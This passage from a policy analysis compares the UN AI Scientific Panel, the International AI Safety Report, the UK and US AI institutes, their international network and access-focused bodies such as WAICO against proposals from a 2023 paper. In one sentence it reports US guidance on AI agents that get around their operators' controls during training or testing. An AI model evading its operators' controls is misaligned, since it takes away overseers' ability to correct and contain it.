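The members first met in March 2026 and released the preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. The United Nations (2026) announced that the first comprehensive report would follow in 2027. The preliminary report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to child safety, and focuses on the general-purpose systems that concerned Ho and colleagues. The Panel describes opportunities such as earlier detection of breast cancer and faster discovery of materials. It also reports a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI agents can complete doubled every four to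 seven months, and finds no scientific guarantee that such agents will follow their instructions.

The Panel also lists questions that it cannot answer with confidence. Economists do not know whether productivity gains in single tasks will add up to gains for whole economies, and there is little evidence that governance instruments work. In 2023, Ho and colleagues had complained that research was scarce and that experts disagreed widely, so listing open questions is part of the job they had in mind. The members endorse the report only as a "broad consensus", and no member has to agree with every point.

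This shows that the Panel is operating and is more than an imitation of the IPCC. It is too early to rule out Gray's zombie category, which depends on results over years.

### The Safety Report

The Safety Report is older than the UN Panel and much narrower. The UK government commissioned it at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, with the support of 28 countries and the European Union. Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the 2023 paper and now also co-chairs the UN Panel, leads the report. An interim edition appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in early 2026.

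*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes how the UK alone set the procedures for the interim edition and gave the chair full editorial control. An advisory panel with representatives from thirty countries, the EU and the UN could comment on drafts and record dissent, but could not block the text. Ireland's representative used this right to complain that the tone was "excessively negative". Senior advisers from universities, companies, civil society and government also contributed.

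The writers reviewed research on what general-purpose AI can do, how well developers can test it and make it safer, and which risks it poses. They did not review its benefits or cover narrower tools such as facial recognition and recommendation algorithms, which already affect many people. They relied on published sources they judged high-quality, including some that were not peer-reviewed, because important AI research often appears outside journals. They could not include confidential company data or classified information.

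Pouget and colleagues still called the interim edition the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of risks from advanced AI. Its scope was deliberately narrow, so that it could be useful quickly. Its sponsors never set out to found a Commission on Frontier AI, so the missing half of the Commission's subject counts as incomplete adoption but not as a failure to keep a commitment.

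### How the two bodies compare with the Commission

The checklist for the Commission has four essential features.

| Essential feature | UN Panel | Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental standing | Present: the General Assembly created it and appoints its members | Partly present: many states back it, but the UK set its rules |
| Expert assessment of opportunities and risks | Present, with military uses excluded | Partly present: risks only |
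| Scientific rigour | Partly present: only a preliminary report so far | Present: repeated, specialised reviews of the research |
| Buffer between experts and policymakers | Present, with some political influence over appointments | Present: the chair controls the text |

Whether the Panel scores as intergovernmental depends on what the word means. Governments create the UN Panel and appoint its members, but the members serve in a personal capacity and, unlike in the IPCC, governments do not approve the texts. Someone who thinks governments must take part in an intergovernmental body's work would mark this feature as only partly present. The 2023 paper gives more support to the generous reading, that creating the body and appointing its members is enough, because Ho and colleagues say only that the Commission "might" adopt the IPCC's approval procedure if legitimacy were the main concern.

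Pouget and colleagues wanted the UN to choose something closer to the IPCC. They argued that scientists and officials who write a report together are more likely to act on it, and that the UN is unusually good at bringing governments together. Of the three models they compared, they thought the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation was the least suitable, and it is the one nearest to the eventual Panel. Its scientists report to the General Assembly, and governments review their drafts but do not approve them. This works for radiation, they said, partly because the science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economic questions. AI changes quickly and has large economic stakes.

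By Pouget and colleagues' standard, the UN gave up a source of political commitment. But that source would have weakened the buffer, which Ho and colleagues said a Commission would "benefit from, if not require". It would also have been slow, since an IPCC assessment usually takes five to seven years. A body that fully met Pouget and colleagues' standard could therefore do worse on the 2023 checklist.

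The UN Panel is only partly insulated from governments. According to Minkara, the Secretary-General has to consider governments' nominees, and some members come from government. But each member has promised not to take instructions from any government, and the members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, as Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* notes. Ho and colleagues wanted both broad geographic representation and leading experts, and warned that these aims might conflict. Some political influence over membership is hard to avoid in a body that has to represent the whole world.

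That reach is also new relative to the 2023 baseline. The UN's advisory body examined seven AI initiatives outside the UN, including those of the OECD, the G7 and the Bletchley summit. Seven countries took part in all of them and 118 in none. The Panel is the first body for scientific assessment of AI to work for all 193 UN member states.

### Is the Panel's mandate hollow?

Four features of the UN Panel's mandate might support a charge of hollowing. One is that the Panel may not tell governments what to do, since the resolution describes its reports as "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". But the 2023 paper by Ho and colleagues suggested almost the same wording, saying that a Commission might take over the IPCC's aim of being "policy-relevant" without being "policy-prescriptive". The mandate is therefore modest by design on this point. Its reliance on existing research also follows the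 proposal, since the Commission's core task was also assessment.

The exclusion of military AI is more serious, because Ho and colleagues want the Commission to assess dual-use capabilities, meaning those with both civilian and military or criminal uses. A system that helps to design medicines might also help to design a weapon, so the resolution leaves out part of this subject. They are unlikely to have seen military AI as central to the Commission's work, since they do not name it among the Commission's subjects and they rate consensus-building as no help with geopolitical risks.

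In its preliminary report, the Panel treats the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies as outside its mandate where the military domain is concerned. It still discusses misuse by people who do not act for a state, but says the evidence there is too weak for firm conclusions. The General Assembly addresses military AI in a separate resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, which excludes civilian AI. The UN therefore covers both domains, but questions about systems with both military and civilian uses may not fit well in either. The Panel's exclusion removes part of one subject that the 2023 paper wanted covered, a real but limited loss that leaves the core task intact.

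The Panel also has no right to information from AI companies, although much of the best evidence about frontier systems is confidential. The resolution is weak on this point by the standard of the advisory body's 2024 report, which aimed to reduce companies' advantage in knowledge. The 2023 paper proposes model access for the AI Safety Project but not for the Commission, so the omission is not a shortfall against the paper's proposal for the Commission.

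Finally, the Panel's future is uncertain. The Assembly may decide whether to continue its terms of reference during the 2027 review of the Compact, although the members' terms run until February 2029. The first comprehensive report is due in the same year. Because the Panel also depends on donors, governments could easily let it fade without formally abolishing it. But the risk of expiry does not make the Panel's mandate hollow now, and Ho and colleagues did not ask for a permanent one. A scorer should record the risk under resources and date, and score the Panel again after the review.

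The criticism that the Panel's mandate was hollowed out is therefore partly right when compared with the 2024 plan, but mostly wrong when compared with the 2023 proposal. The Panel may still be disappointing, but much of that disappointment also applies to the Commission as its designers described it.

### Whether two partial bodies make one Commission

In the table, the UN Panel is stronger on worldwide standing and coverage of opportunities, while the Safety Report is stronger on technical depth and length of record. If a scorer took the better mark for each feature, the two together would meet the whole checklist.

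Pouget and colleagues give the best argument for counting them together. Writing a year before the UN resolution, they concluded that no single institution could meet all the demands on an international assessment of AI. A broad membership wins political support but slows the work, and covering many subjects interests more countries but leaves less time for the hardest technical questions. They recommended a UN report on many aspects of AI alongside a yearly report by independent scientists on the risks of advanced systems, which is roughly what now exists. On this view, governments found a better way to do the Commission's work by dividing it between two reports.

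But Pouget and colleagues also set conditions. The second report would need a permanent home, lasting funds and wider membership than the UK-led process had. The two bodies would need to coordinate, for instance through a written agreement making the independent report a formal input to the UN's work, while staying separate enough that a dispute in one did not hold up the other. Resolution 79/325 does not mention the Safety Report, but the two bodies are informally connected. Bengio has a leading role in both, and the UN Panel repeatedly cites the 2026 Safety Report, including for its claims about progress in AI capabilities and the difficulty of making policy before there is enough evidence.

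Those citations carry some of the Safety Report's technical work into a document addressed to every UN member. But a government that accepts the UN Panel's authority has no particular reason to accept a finding that appears only in the Safety Report, and no procedure settles which body is right if they disagree. Ho and colleagues wanted the Commission to "establish a scientific position" on opportunities and risks together, whereas two bodies can each establish their own.

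Whether to score the Safety Report and the UN Panel together therefore depends on the scoring rule. Under the function rules, it matters only whether someone does the work, so the Safety Report's depth can make up for what is still preliminary in the UN Panel's work. The all-features rule applies to a single institution, so each body has to pass alone, even though the same scientist helps to lead both. The 2023 paper's remark about "less institutionalized" panels is ambiguous, so the Safety Report could count either as a partial Commission or as the paper's alternative to one.

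## The AI Safety Project and the problem of renamed and national bodies

National governments now do most of the research that Ho and colleagues wanted an AI Safety Project to do. The UK's AI Security Institute studies and tests advanced models, a much smaller American centre does some of the same work, and an international Network connects them to similar offices elsewhere. All three have changed their names, the American centre twice. Scoring the Project therefore means deciding how much a national body can count towards an international proposal, and whether a renamed body still does the same work.

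### Tests for stand-ins and renamed bodies

A national stand-in is a national body that performs a function proposed for an international institution. A useful test is whether the function would survive if the host state withdrew. If one member left CERN, the laboratory would lose money, but the others could keep it running. If the British government closed the AI Security Institute, no other government would have to pay its staff or repeat its evaluations. The work might still survive if another country was already doing it, so the test applies to the function as well as the organisation.

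When a body continues all or part of its work under a new name, the scorer should check whether its tasks, staff and budget also changed. If none did, the score should stay the same. If only the tasks changed, the government has redirected the body, and the score should depend on the new tasks. A body can also keep the same list of tasks but lose the people who could carry them out. These changes may come before or after the renaming, so the scorer has to look at the months on either side.

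Both tests depend on what counts as safety research. Ho and colleagues mention three kinds: evaluating how dangerous or unreliable AI systems are, finding training methods that make them safer, and working out how to deploy them, including security, monitoring and responses to accidents. An institute that only evaluates models performs part of the function.

### The two candidates of 2023

Ho and colleagues named the UK's Foundation Model Taskforce and the US Multilateral AI Research Institute as possible beginnings of an AI Safety Project. Neither plan was mainly about safety when governments or their advisers first proposed it.

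The British government announced the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 with £100 million. Foundation models are large AI systems, such as those behind ChatGPT, that can be used for many different tasks. According to *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the Taskforce would build "sovereign" national capabilities and spread the use of these models across the economy. It would spend the money on infrastructure and on buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. In June the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair. The announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, gave safety research much more prominence than the April one had. The 2023 paper appeared a few weeks later, while the Taskforce's purpose was still shifting.

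The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body created by Congress, recommended the American candidate in 2021 as a multilateral institute where the United States and its allies would do AI research together. In late 2023, the Biden administration instead set up the US AI Safety Institute as an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). That office answers to one government and has a separate origin, so it cannot count as the multilateral institute under another name. The British Taskforce, by contrast, has a direct successor.

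### From taskforce to security institute

On 2 November 2023, at the end of the Bletchley summit, the British government turned the Taskforce, by then called the Frontier AI Taskforce, into the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists three functions for the institute: evaluating advanced AI, doing foundational safety research, and sharing information with other governments, companies and the public. The Taskforce's other jobs, finding uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening the country's AI capabilities, stayed with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

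This renaming therefore came with a large change in tasks, which made the body much more like the proposed Safety Project. Its staff and funding hardly changed. The Taskforce's researchers became the core of the institute, Hogarth remained chair, and the government promised to continue the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money.

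The institute also got some of the resources on the Project's checklist. It would have priority access to the government's AI Research Resource, including Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. Leading companies had promised the Taskforce priority access to their models, and the government said it would ask them to extend this to the institute. Access to models was voluntary, and the institute could not block a release or certify a model as safe. Neither limit lowers its score here, because Ho and colleagues wanted the Project to get models through agreements with developers and did not propose making it a regulator.

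When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the department employed one AI researcher. Within a year the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, according to the AI Safety Institute (2024). It had also formed partnerships with 22 organisations, according to its account of its approach to evaluations. Its three research directors included Yarin Gal, an Oxford academic, and Geoffrey Irving, who came from Google DeepMind. Ho and colleagues had warned that a Safety Project might draw safety researchers away from the companies building the most advanced systems, and Irving's move is a small example of this. They suggested that researchers could hold posts in both places. The institute planned a similar arrangement, in which companies would lend it staff.

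The institute was also to house the secretariat for the Safety Report. The British government could therefore disrupt an international scientific assessment, as well as Britain's own research, by closing the institute.

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the second renaming, to the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. He said the new name reflected the body's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. "The work of the AI Security Institute won't change," he said in the UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. But the same announcement created a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech.

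Kyle somewhat overstated the continuity. In 2023 the government named four priorities for the institute's early evaluations: capabilities that criminals or attackers could use, effects on society (including biased outputs and discrimination), weaknesses in safeguards, and loss of human control. Freedom of speech was not on the list, so dropping it was a smaller change than dropping bias.

Some outside accounts overstated the change. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* says the institute is now devoted to countering AI cyber threats, although Kyle had also assigned it work on weapons and several kinds of crime. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) added that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI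 Safety Institute transition* describes the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a turn towards defence and national security. The partnership did bring the institute closer to the military, but the 2023 plan had already included help from defence and intelligence experts.

This barely affects the Safety Project's score. Ho and colleagues define safety research by dangerous capabilities and unreliable behaviour, and their definition does not mention bias. Someone who thinks AI safety should include discrimination would reasonably see the new title as a loss, but it is a loss relative to the institute's earlier plans, not to the 2023 proposal.

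Kyle's letter is better evidence of a national stand-in's weakness. He writes that he has "instructed" the institute to take a leading role in testing models wherever they come from, whether or not their developers release them openly. An international Safety Project might well have chosen the same task, but here one minister set the priority and a successor could change it. In his statement to Parliament (Parallel Parliament, 2025), he promised to share the research with Britain's allies, while Ho and colleagues wanted safety findings published for use worldwide.

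### From safety to standards to "super intelligence"

The US AI Safety Institute began with a similar purpose. It studied the risks of AI systems and offered guidance on reducing them, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. That autumn the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it. The two governments that Ho and colleagues expected to lead a Safety Project were therefore briefly doing a little of its work together.

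On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) kept the body within NIST and made it responsible for reaching voluntary agreements with developers and testing models for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks. CAISI would also assess rival countries' AI, resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology and help to ensure American dominance of international AI standards.

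Commentators on American AI policy disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the institute continuing its core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competition with other countries.

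Both had a point, because the centre kept its testing work but took on a more nationalist purpose. The testing work matters more for judging its function, and the new purpose for judging whether it could become part of an international project. Other governments might share test results with a body that also works for American dominance of standards, but they would have less reason to let it lead them.

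The next change of title was much simpler. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* reports that the new term covers exactly the technologies that US law already calls artificial intelligence. By 16 October the centre was publishing as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* shows. The order gives scorers no reason to read the new title as a sign that the centre had moved on to machines far more capable than people.

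The more serious changes happened between the two renamings. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also served as the centre's acting director since. Other staff have left. By August members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its safety reports on particular AI systems. The centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget.

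In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics feared that the administration might alter or suppress findings to please technology companies. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. In either case, the centre's independence would depend on a single administration.

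The centre is still active. In October it worked with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency on ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents get around their operators' controls during training or testing. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, and draw on the centre's experience of testing frontier models, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Ho and colleagues include responses to accidents in safety research, but guidance for companies is a smaller contribution than new research.

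The American case is a partial example of the withdrawal test. The US government kept its institute but left it small and without a leader, and stopped publishing the institute's findings on individual models. The function survived because the UK had its own institute. Two national institutes are therefore a safer substitute for an international body than one, even without a treaty. But no agreement requires either country to make up for the other's cuts, and the British institute still needs cooperation from mostly American companies.

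### The Network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes comes closest to joining these national efforts together. It launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Its ten founding members, which did not include China, were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US.

The US institute was the Network's first chair. At the launch, governments and private funders pledged more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content. These were separate pledges, not a common budget like CERN's.

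The members also reported their first joint test, in which American, British and Singaporean experts led an evaluation of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They tested its general academic knowledge, its ability to work in several languages and its tendency to make up facts that were not in a text it was given. One aim was to learn how differences in method affected the results. Later joint exercises tested models in more languages and looked at AI agents. Meta had published the weights of Llama 3.1, so anyone with enough computing power could study it. The Llama test was real international research, but it did not show that the Network could obtain a company's confidential models. Ho and colleagues expected obtaining such models to be one of the Project's hardest problems.

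In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The UK became Network Coordinator, with a role in shaping the group's work. The ten members were the same as at the launch, except that the EU was listed in place of the Commission.

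The Network dropped the word "safety" from its title and also narrowed its stated purpose. Its founding statement was about advancing AI safety in general, while the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* says that the Network has "re-focused" on the science of evaluation, which is only one of the three kinds of safety research in the 2023 paper. The new title therefore describes this smaller task fairly accurately. The loss may be slight in practice, because the joint exercises were evaluations even under the old name.

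The members continued to work out international best practice at a later meeting in Seoul and issued a document on it, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. Other governments and companies have begun to rely on this work. In November 2026 the signatories of the Paris Call, a declaration on AI security, promised to use it in a common framework for evaluating advanced models, ABC Color reports.

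The Network would probably survive losing any one member more easily than a national institute would survive losing its government's support. It has already continued through a change in American priorities and a change of leading country. But its members do most of the work in their own institutes. If the UK left, the Network would lose its coordinator and its best-funded test of whether governments can do this research. The remaining members could keep meeting, but they would have much less to share.

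### Joint money for alignment research

The British institute also pays for outside research through the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund it launched in July 2025 for work on keeping advanced AI systems under human control and acting as people intend. Its partners included Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. Researchers could apply for grants of up to £1 million, and Amazon offered cloud computing.

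This fund is closer to the Safety Project in some ways than the Network is. It pays for work to make systems safer as well as to measure them, and it combines public and private money from more than one country. Ho and colleagues wanted such a mixture of governments, companies and civil society. However, a grant fund supports researchers in their own universities and laboratories, whereas the 2023 paper describes a single institution whose researchers would share engineers, computers and models, and work as a community.

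The amounts are also small compared with the budgets of the institutions the Project was modelled on. If $10 million is about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, that budget is around $80 million, while CERN spends more than a billion Swiss francs a year. AI safety research might achieve a great deal with less money because it does not need a particle accelerator. But Ho and colleagues did ask for research "at an ambitious scale". Later plans for a "CERN for AI" often have that scale but a different purpose.

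### How the four efforts compare with the Project

The checklist gives the AI Safety Project three essential features, and each effort has some of them.

| Essential feature | UK institute | US centre | Network | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large computing resources and engineering capacity | Partly present: national supercomputers and a sizeable team | Partly present at best, on $10 million a year | Not among its stated tasks | Partly present: grants and cloud computing |
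| Model access by agreement with leading developers | Present for testing; access to weights unknown | Present for testing; access to weights unknown | Through its members | Unknown |
| Leading researchers at work together | Partly present: a strong team in one country | Partly present: staff losses and no permanent director | Partly present: meetings and joint tests | Partly present: shared funding, separate workplaces |

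The UK institute scores highest, which is awkward because it is the least international of the three stronger candidates. None of the three features requires a second country, so under the all-features rule, which uses the lowest score, the institute could count as a partial AI Safety Project by itself. If the scorer adds "more than one country takes part in running it" as a fourth essential feature, the institute scores zero. The Network meets that condition but has no large shared computing resources, so it also scores zero.

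There is a good case for leaving out the fourth feature. The 2023 paper allows for a Project that is not intergovernmental and starts with the US and UK, and it suggests restricting membership to protect companies' models. National bodies also have an advantage in some of this work. The British government argued in 2023 that only governments can run tests that require very sensitive national security knowledge. If a broad international team tested whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, it might find it hard to avoid spreading that knowledge. On this reading, the British and American institutes are the start the paper predicted, and the Network is the next step.

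Ho and colleagues say they don't require an intergovernmental body because the Project should benefit from experts in companies and civil society. They wanted more participants in an international collaboration, and eventually a broad membership so that countries around the world would accept its research. The Network had the same ten members in December 2025 as at its launch, and one of the two governments that were supposed to lead has since let its own institute shrink.

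An international body can change direction only if several governments agree. A minister's instruction was enough to redirect the British institute, and the American one lost a director within days of hiring him. This difference is large enough to make participation by more than one country essential to the AI Safety Project. The two national institutes should therefore earn credit under a rule that counts work at any level, but not under one that requires an international body. The Network and the Alignment Project deserve partial credit even under the second rule, for joint tests and joint funding that did not exist in July 2023.

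## The Frontier AI Collaborative and the problem of borrowed names

By December 2026 no international organisation had taken on the whole job that Ho and colleagues described for a Frontier AI Collaborative, which was to give underserved societies access to the most advanced AI and help them use it. Several bodies had taken on parts of it. A few plans have names that would lead a reader of the 2023 paper to expect work they don't do. The president of the European Commission has likened a computing programme to a "CERN for AI", and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) has launched an AI for Good Global Commission, whose name resembles that of the paper's Commission on Frontier AI.

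### What a borrowed name can hide

A body has a borrowed name when it takes its name from a proposal, or from an older institution the proposal was modeled on, but does different work. The reverse happened with Britain's AI Security Institute, which changed its name and kept most of its tasks. A borrowed name can lead a scorer to record a false positive by crediting a proposal that nobody has carried out.

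Borrowed names can cause confusion without anyone intending it. CERN is the best-known case of many countries sharing one laboratory, so its name is a convenient way to ask for something large and cooperative. But some people admire CERN for its pooled budget or shared machines, while others care more about its open publication of results. The phrase "CERN for AI" leaves unclear which of these to copy and what the laboratory would study.

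Ho and colleagues used CERN as a model only for the Safety Project, and also cited how CERN handles inventions. The Project would publish its safety findings, but its members could jointly own other valuable discoveries or license them cheaply, which would give countries a reason to join.

Others had already compared AI projects to CERN for different purposes. In a 2017 New York Times article, Gary Marcus pointed to CERN when he called for an international effort to teach machines to read. In March 2023 LAION, a German non-profit that publishes open data for training AI, started a petition for a publicly funded supercomputing centre with 100,000 AI chips. The centre would train open-source models and study their safety, so this "CERN" combined the work of two of the institutions that Ho and colleagues kept apart.

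The European plan came with by far the most money. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", very large computing centres where European scientists and companies could develop the biggest models. She called the public-private partnership "akin to a CERN for AI". The €20 billion was a target for public and private investment, so the announcement does not show that anyone has spent it.

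This plan scores nothing for the AI Safety Project, because a computing centre for model developers is not a safety laboratory, even if some of its users study safety. A scorer could easily mistake it for a success because it has the right model's name, the backing of a major international body and a funding target more than 200 times the UK institute's annual budget. The plan fits better under "develop frontier AI", a function that Ho and colleagues gave to the Collaborative. But it scores very little there too, because it is meant to help Europe compete, while the Collaborative's essential function is access for underserved societies and development is optional.

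The label "Manhattan Project" has had a similar history. In May 2023 Samuel Hammond called in Politico for a Manhattan Project for AI safety, and Ho and colleagues cite his article as a forerunner of the Safety Project. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, AI that could match or outperform people at most mental tasks. Someone who searched only for the label would mistakenly count the commission's call for a race to build this technology as support for AI safety.

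The simplest way to avoid being misled by a borrowed name is to replace it with a plain description before scoring. For example, "a shared computing service for European model developers" is hard to mistake for an AI Safety Project.

### A commission that promotes access

The AI for Good Global Commission is a less obvious case, because it is unlikely to have taken its title from the 2023 paper. According to *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), it is modeled on the Broadband Commission, which the ITU and UNESCO set up in 2010 to promote internet access. The shared word "Commission" can still mislead a scorer.

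Rwandan President Paul Kagame, ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin and Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, presented the new commission in Geneva in July 2026. Its task is to widen access to AI, build trust and narrow digital divides. By the ITU's count, 2.2 billion people are offline. The Global Commission has more than 40 members, so it is easy to confuse with the UN Panel, whose 40 experts assess evidence. But the commission's members include heads of state, UN leaders and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE.

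That membership alone would rule out the Global Commission as a Commission on Frontier AI, which needs a buffer between experts and policymakers. The Global Commission also has no academics or civil society groups, according to Stokel-Walker. Critics complained in an open letter that states and companies should not shape AI governance by themselves. This objection is serious for a body that speaks for people without access to technology, and it would disqualify a body that claimed to give neutral scientific advice.

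The Global Commission's subject is much closer to the Collaborative's, so it could earn that proposal a little credit, but it could also produce a false positive for another of the 2023 proposals. The credit is small because the Commission promotes access and does not supply it. After 15 years of advocacy by the Broadband Commission, a quarter of the world's population was still offline. More people might have been offline without it, but advocates depend on others to build the networks. The new Commission also cannot make rules, and neither the American nor the Chinese government has joined.

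### Who does the Collaborative's work

Ho and colleagues gave three reasons why the market might not serve everyone. Companies may build systems that work poorly in some languages or reflect the wrong values for some societies. They may charge more than poorer users can pay. They may also protect their secrets by restricting access to a model's inner workings, which can keep outsiders from adapting it for socially useful purposes. A Collaborative could negotiate access on behalf of many countries, or pay companies to develop what those countries needed, much as Gavi does with vaccines.

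Six bodies and plans bear on this work.

| Body or plan | Legal status | Money committed | Services delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Good Global Commission | Advisory group without rule-making power | Unknown | Unknown; its role is mainly advocacy |
| UN-supported capacity-building network | Voluntary cooperation among 27 centres | Unknown | Meetings; amount of training unknown |
| Global AI capacity-building fund | Proposal | None announced | None |
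| Regional computing pools | Proposal | None announced | None |
| Current AI | Foundation with public and private backers | $400 million at launch | Unknown |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Treaty organisation, still being set up | Unknown | None known |

The UN's High-level Advisory Body recommended both the network and the fund in its September 2024 report. According to WAM (2026), the Emirati news agency, António Guterres told an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, that the network had 27 centres of excellence in five regions by 23 November 2026. The fund was still only a proposal from Guterres. A likely reason is that universities and training centres can join a network on their existing budgets, but a fund needs new money from the start.

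The number of centres is also a poor measure of what the network does. Twenty-seven centres might train thousands of officials a year or do little more than stay in touch. Fudan University's *Multiple Major Achievements Released for the First Time!* (2026) reports that members of a Global AI Capacity Development Network, probably the same one, held a roundtable in Shanghai in July 2026. That is evidence of contact between the centres, but to credit the network with education, a scorer would need to know who took its courses and what they could do afterwards.

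At Bridgetown, participants also proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give every country a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run most advanced AI. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the summit's Call to Action urged more investment in poorer countries' AI capacity. Computing pools would contribute to infrastructure, an essential part of the Collaborative, but so far this is only an appeal for money, without any commitment to provide it.

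Current AI comes closest in form to the Collaborative, which Ho and colleagues imagined as an international public-private partnership. France and other governments, companies and philanthropies launched Current AI at the Paris summit in February 2025 to support AI in the public interest, including open data and tools. They announced $400 million and hoped to reach $2.5 billion over five years. But open data and tools are not the same as access to frontier systems, and a scorer would have to check how much of the money had reached people in underserved societies.

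None of the six is known to have acquired or developed a frontier system for its members. This is the largest gap, but providing such a system would not be enough. ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* reports that speakers at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026 said countries also needed long-term investment in education, research and institutions. Lacina Koné, who heads Smart Africa, an alliance for digital development, argued that people want better jobs, health care and schools, not better AI. Ho and colleagues likewise wrote that the obstacles "run much deeper than access alone".

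### China's new organisation

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) could one day do more of the Collaborative's work than any of the others. Premier Li Qiang of China proposed it in July 2025. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, reports that no country had formally announced that it would join before 16 July 2026. On that day 29 countries signed the founding agreement, with Guterres at the ceremony, so a score given a day earlier would have counted only an endorsement.

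China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, reports in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* that it will have a Council to make decisions and a Secretariat in Shanghai to carry them out. Most of the first 37 members are in Asia, Africa and Latin America, including Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa. A Chinese government-linked centre estimates that the 37 members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. Neither the United States nor any EU country was among them.

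The legal position was still unsettled in late 2026. 第一财经's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026) reports that on 9 November a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said there were now 38 founding members, China had been the first to ratify the agreement, and work to set up the organisation was continuing. Russia's government then accepted the agreement. Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* says that the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but gives the same date for the Russian decree accepting it, so the date may apply only to the decree.

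WAICO's first priority is to build capacity through training, joint research and exchanges of policy and technology. It also aims to make AI technologies and services more accessible, match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and support open-source development. The RCC, a communications body of mostly former Soviet states, also lists harmonising technical standards among WAICO's functions, which is closer to what a Governance Organization would do.

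WAICO's stated aims match two of the Collaborative's essential features, access and education, fairly well, though they don't specifically mention cutting-edge systems. WAICO also has an advantage over the UN network because one of its members is home to some of the world's leading AI companies, so it may not have to bargain with outsiders for good models. WAICO earns partial credit now under the rule requiring a new international body with the core mandate, but it would earn none under the function rules until it had provided some access or training.

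WAICO's dependence on China is also a weakness by the standard of the 2023 paper. Ho and colleagues speculated that a "technologically empowered neutral coalition" might calm a race between rival states, because falling behind would matter less to a country that could rely on the coalition's technology. China, one of the two main rivals, proposed WAICO and hosts it. SESEC asks whether WAICO's open membership will lead to real pluralism or to the spread of Chinese-led standards. Members could gain a great deal from Chinese technology either way, but joining would be more like choosing a supplier than entering a neutral coalition.

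### When separate parts make a whole

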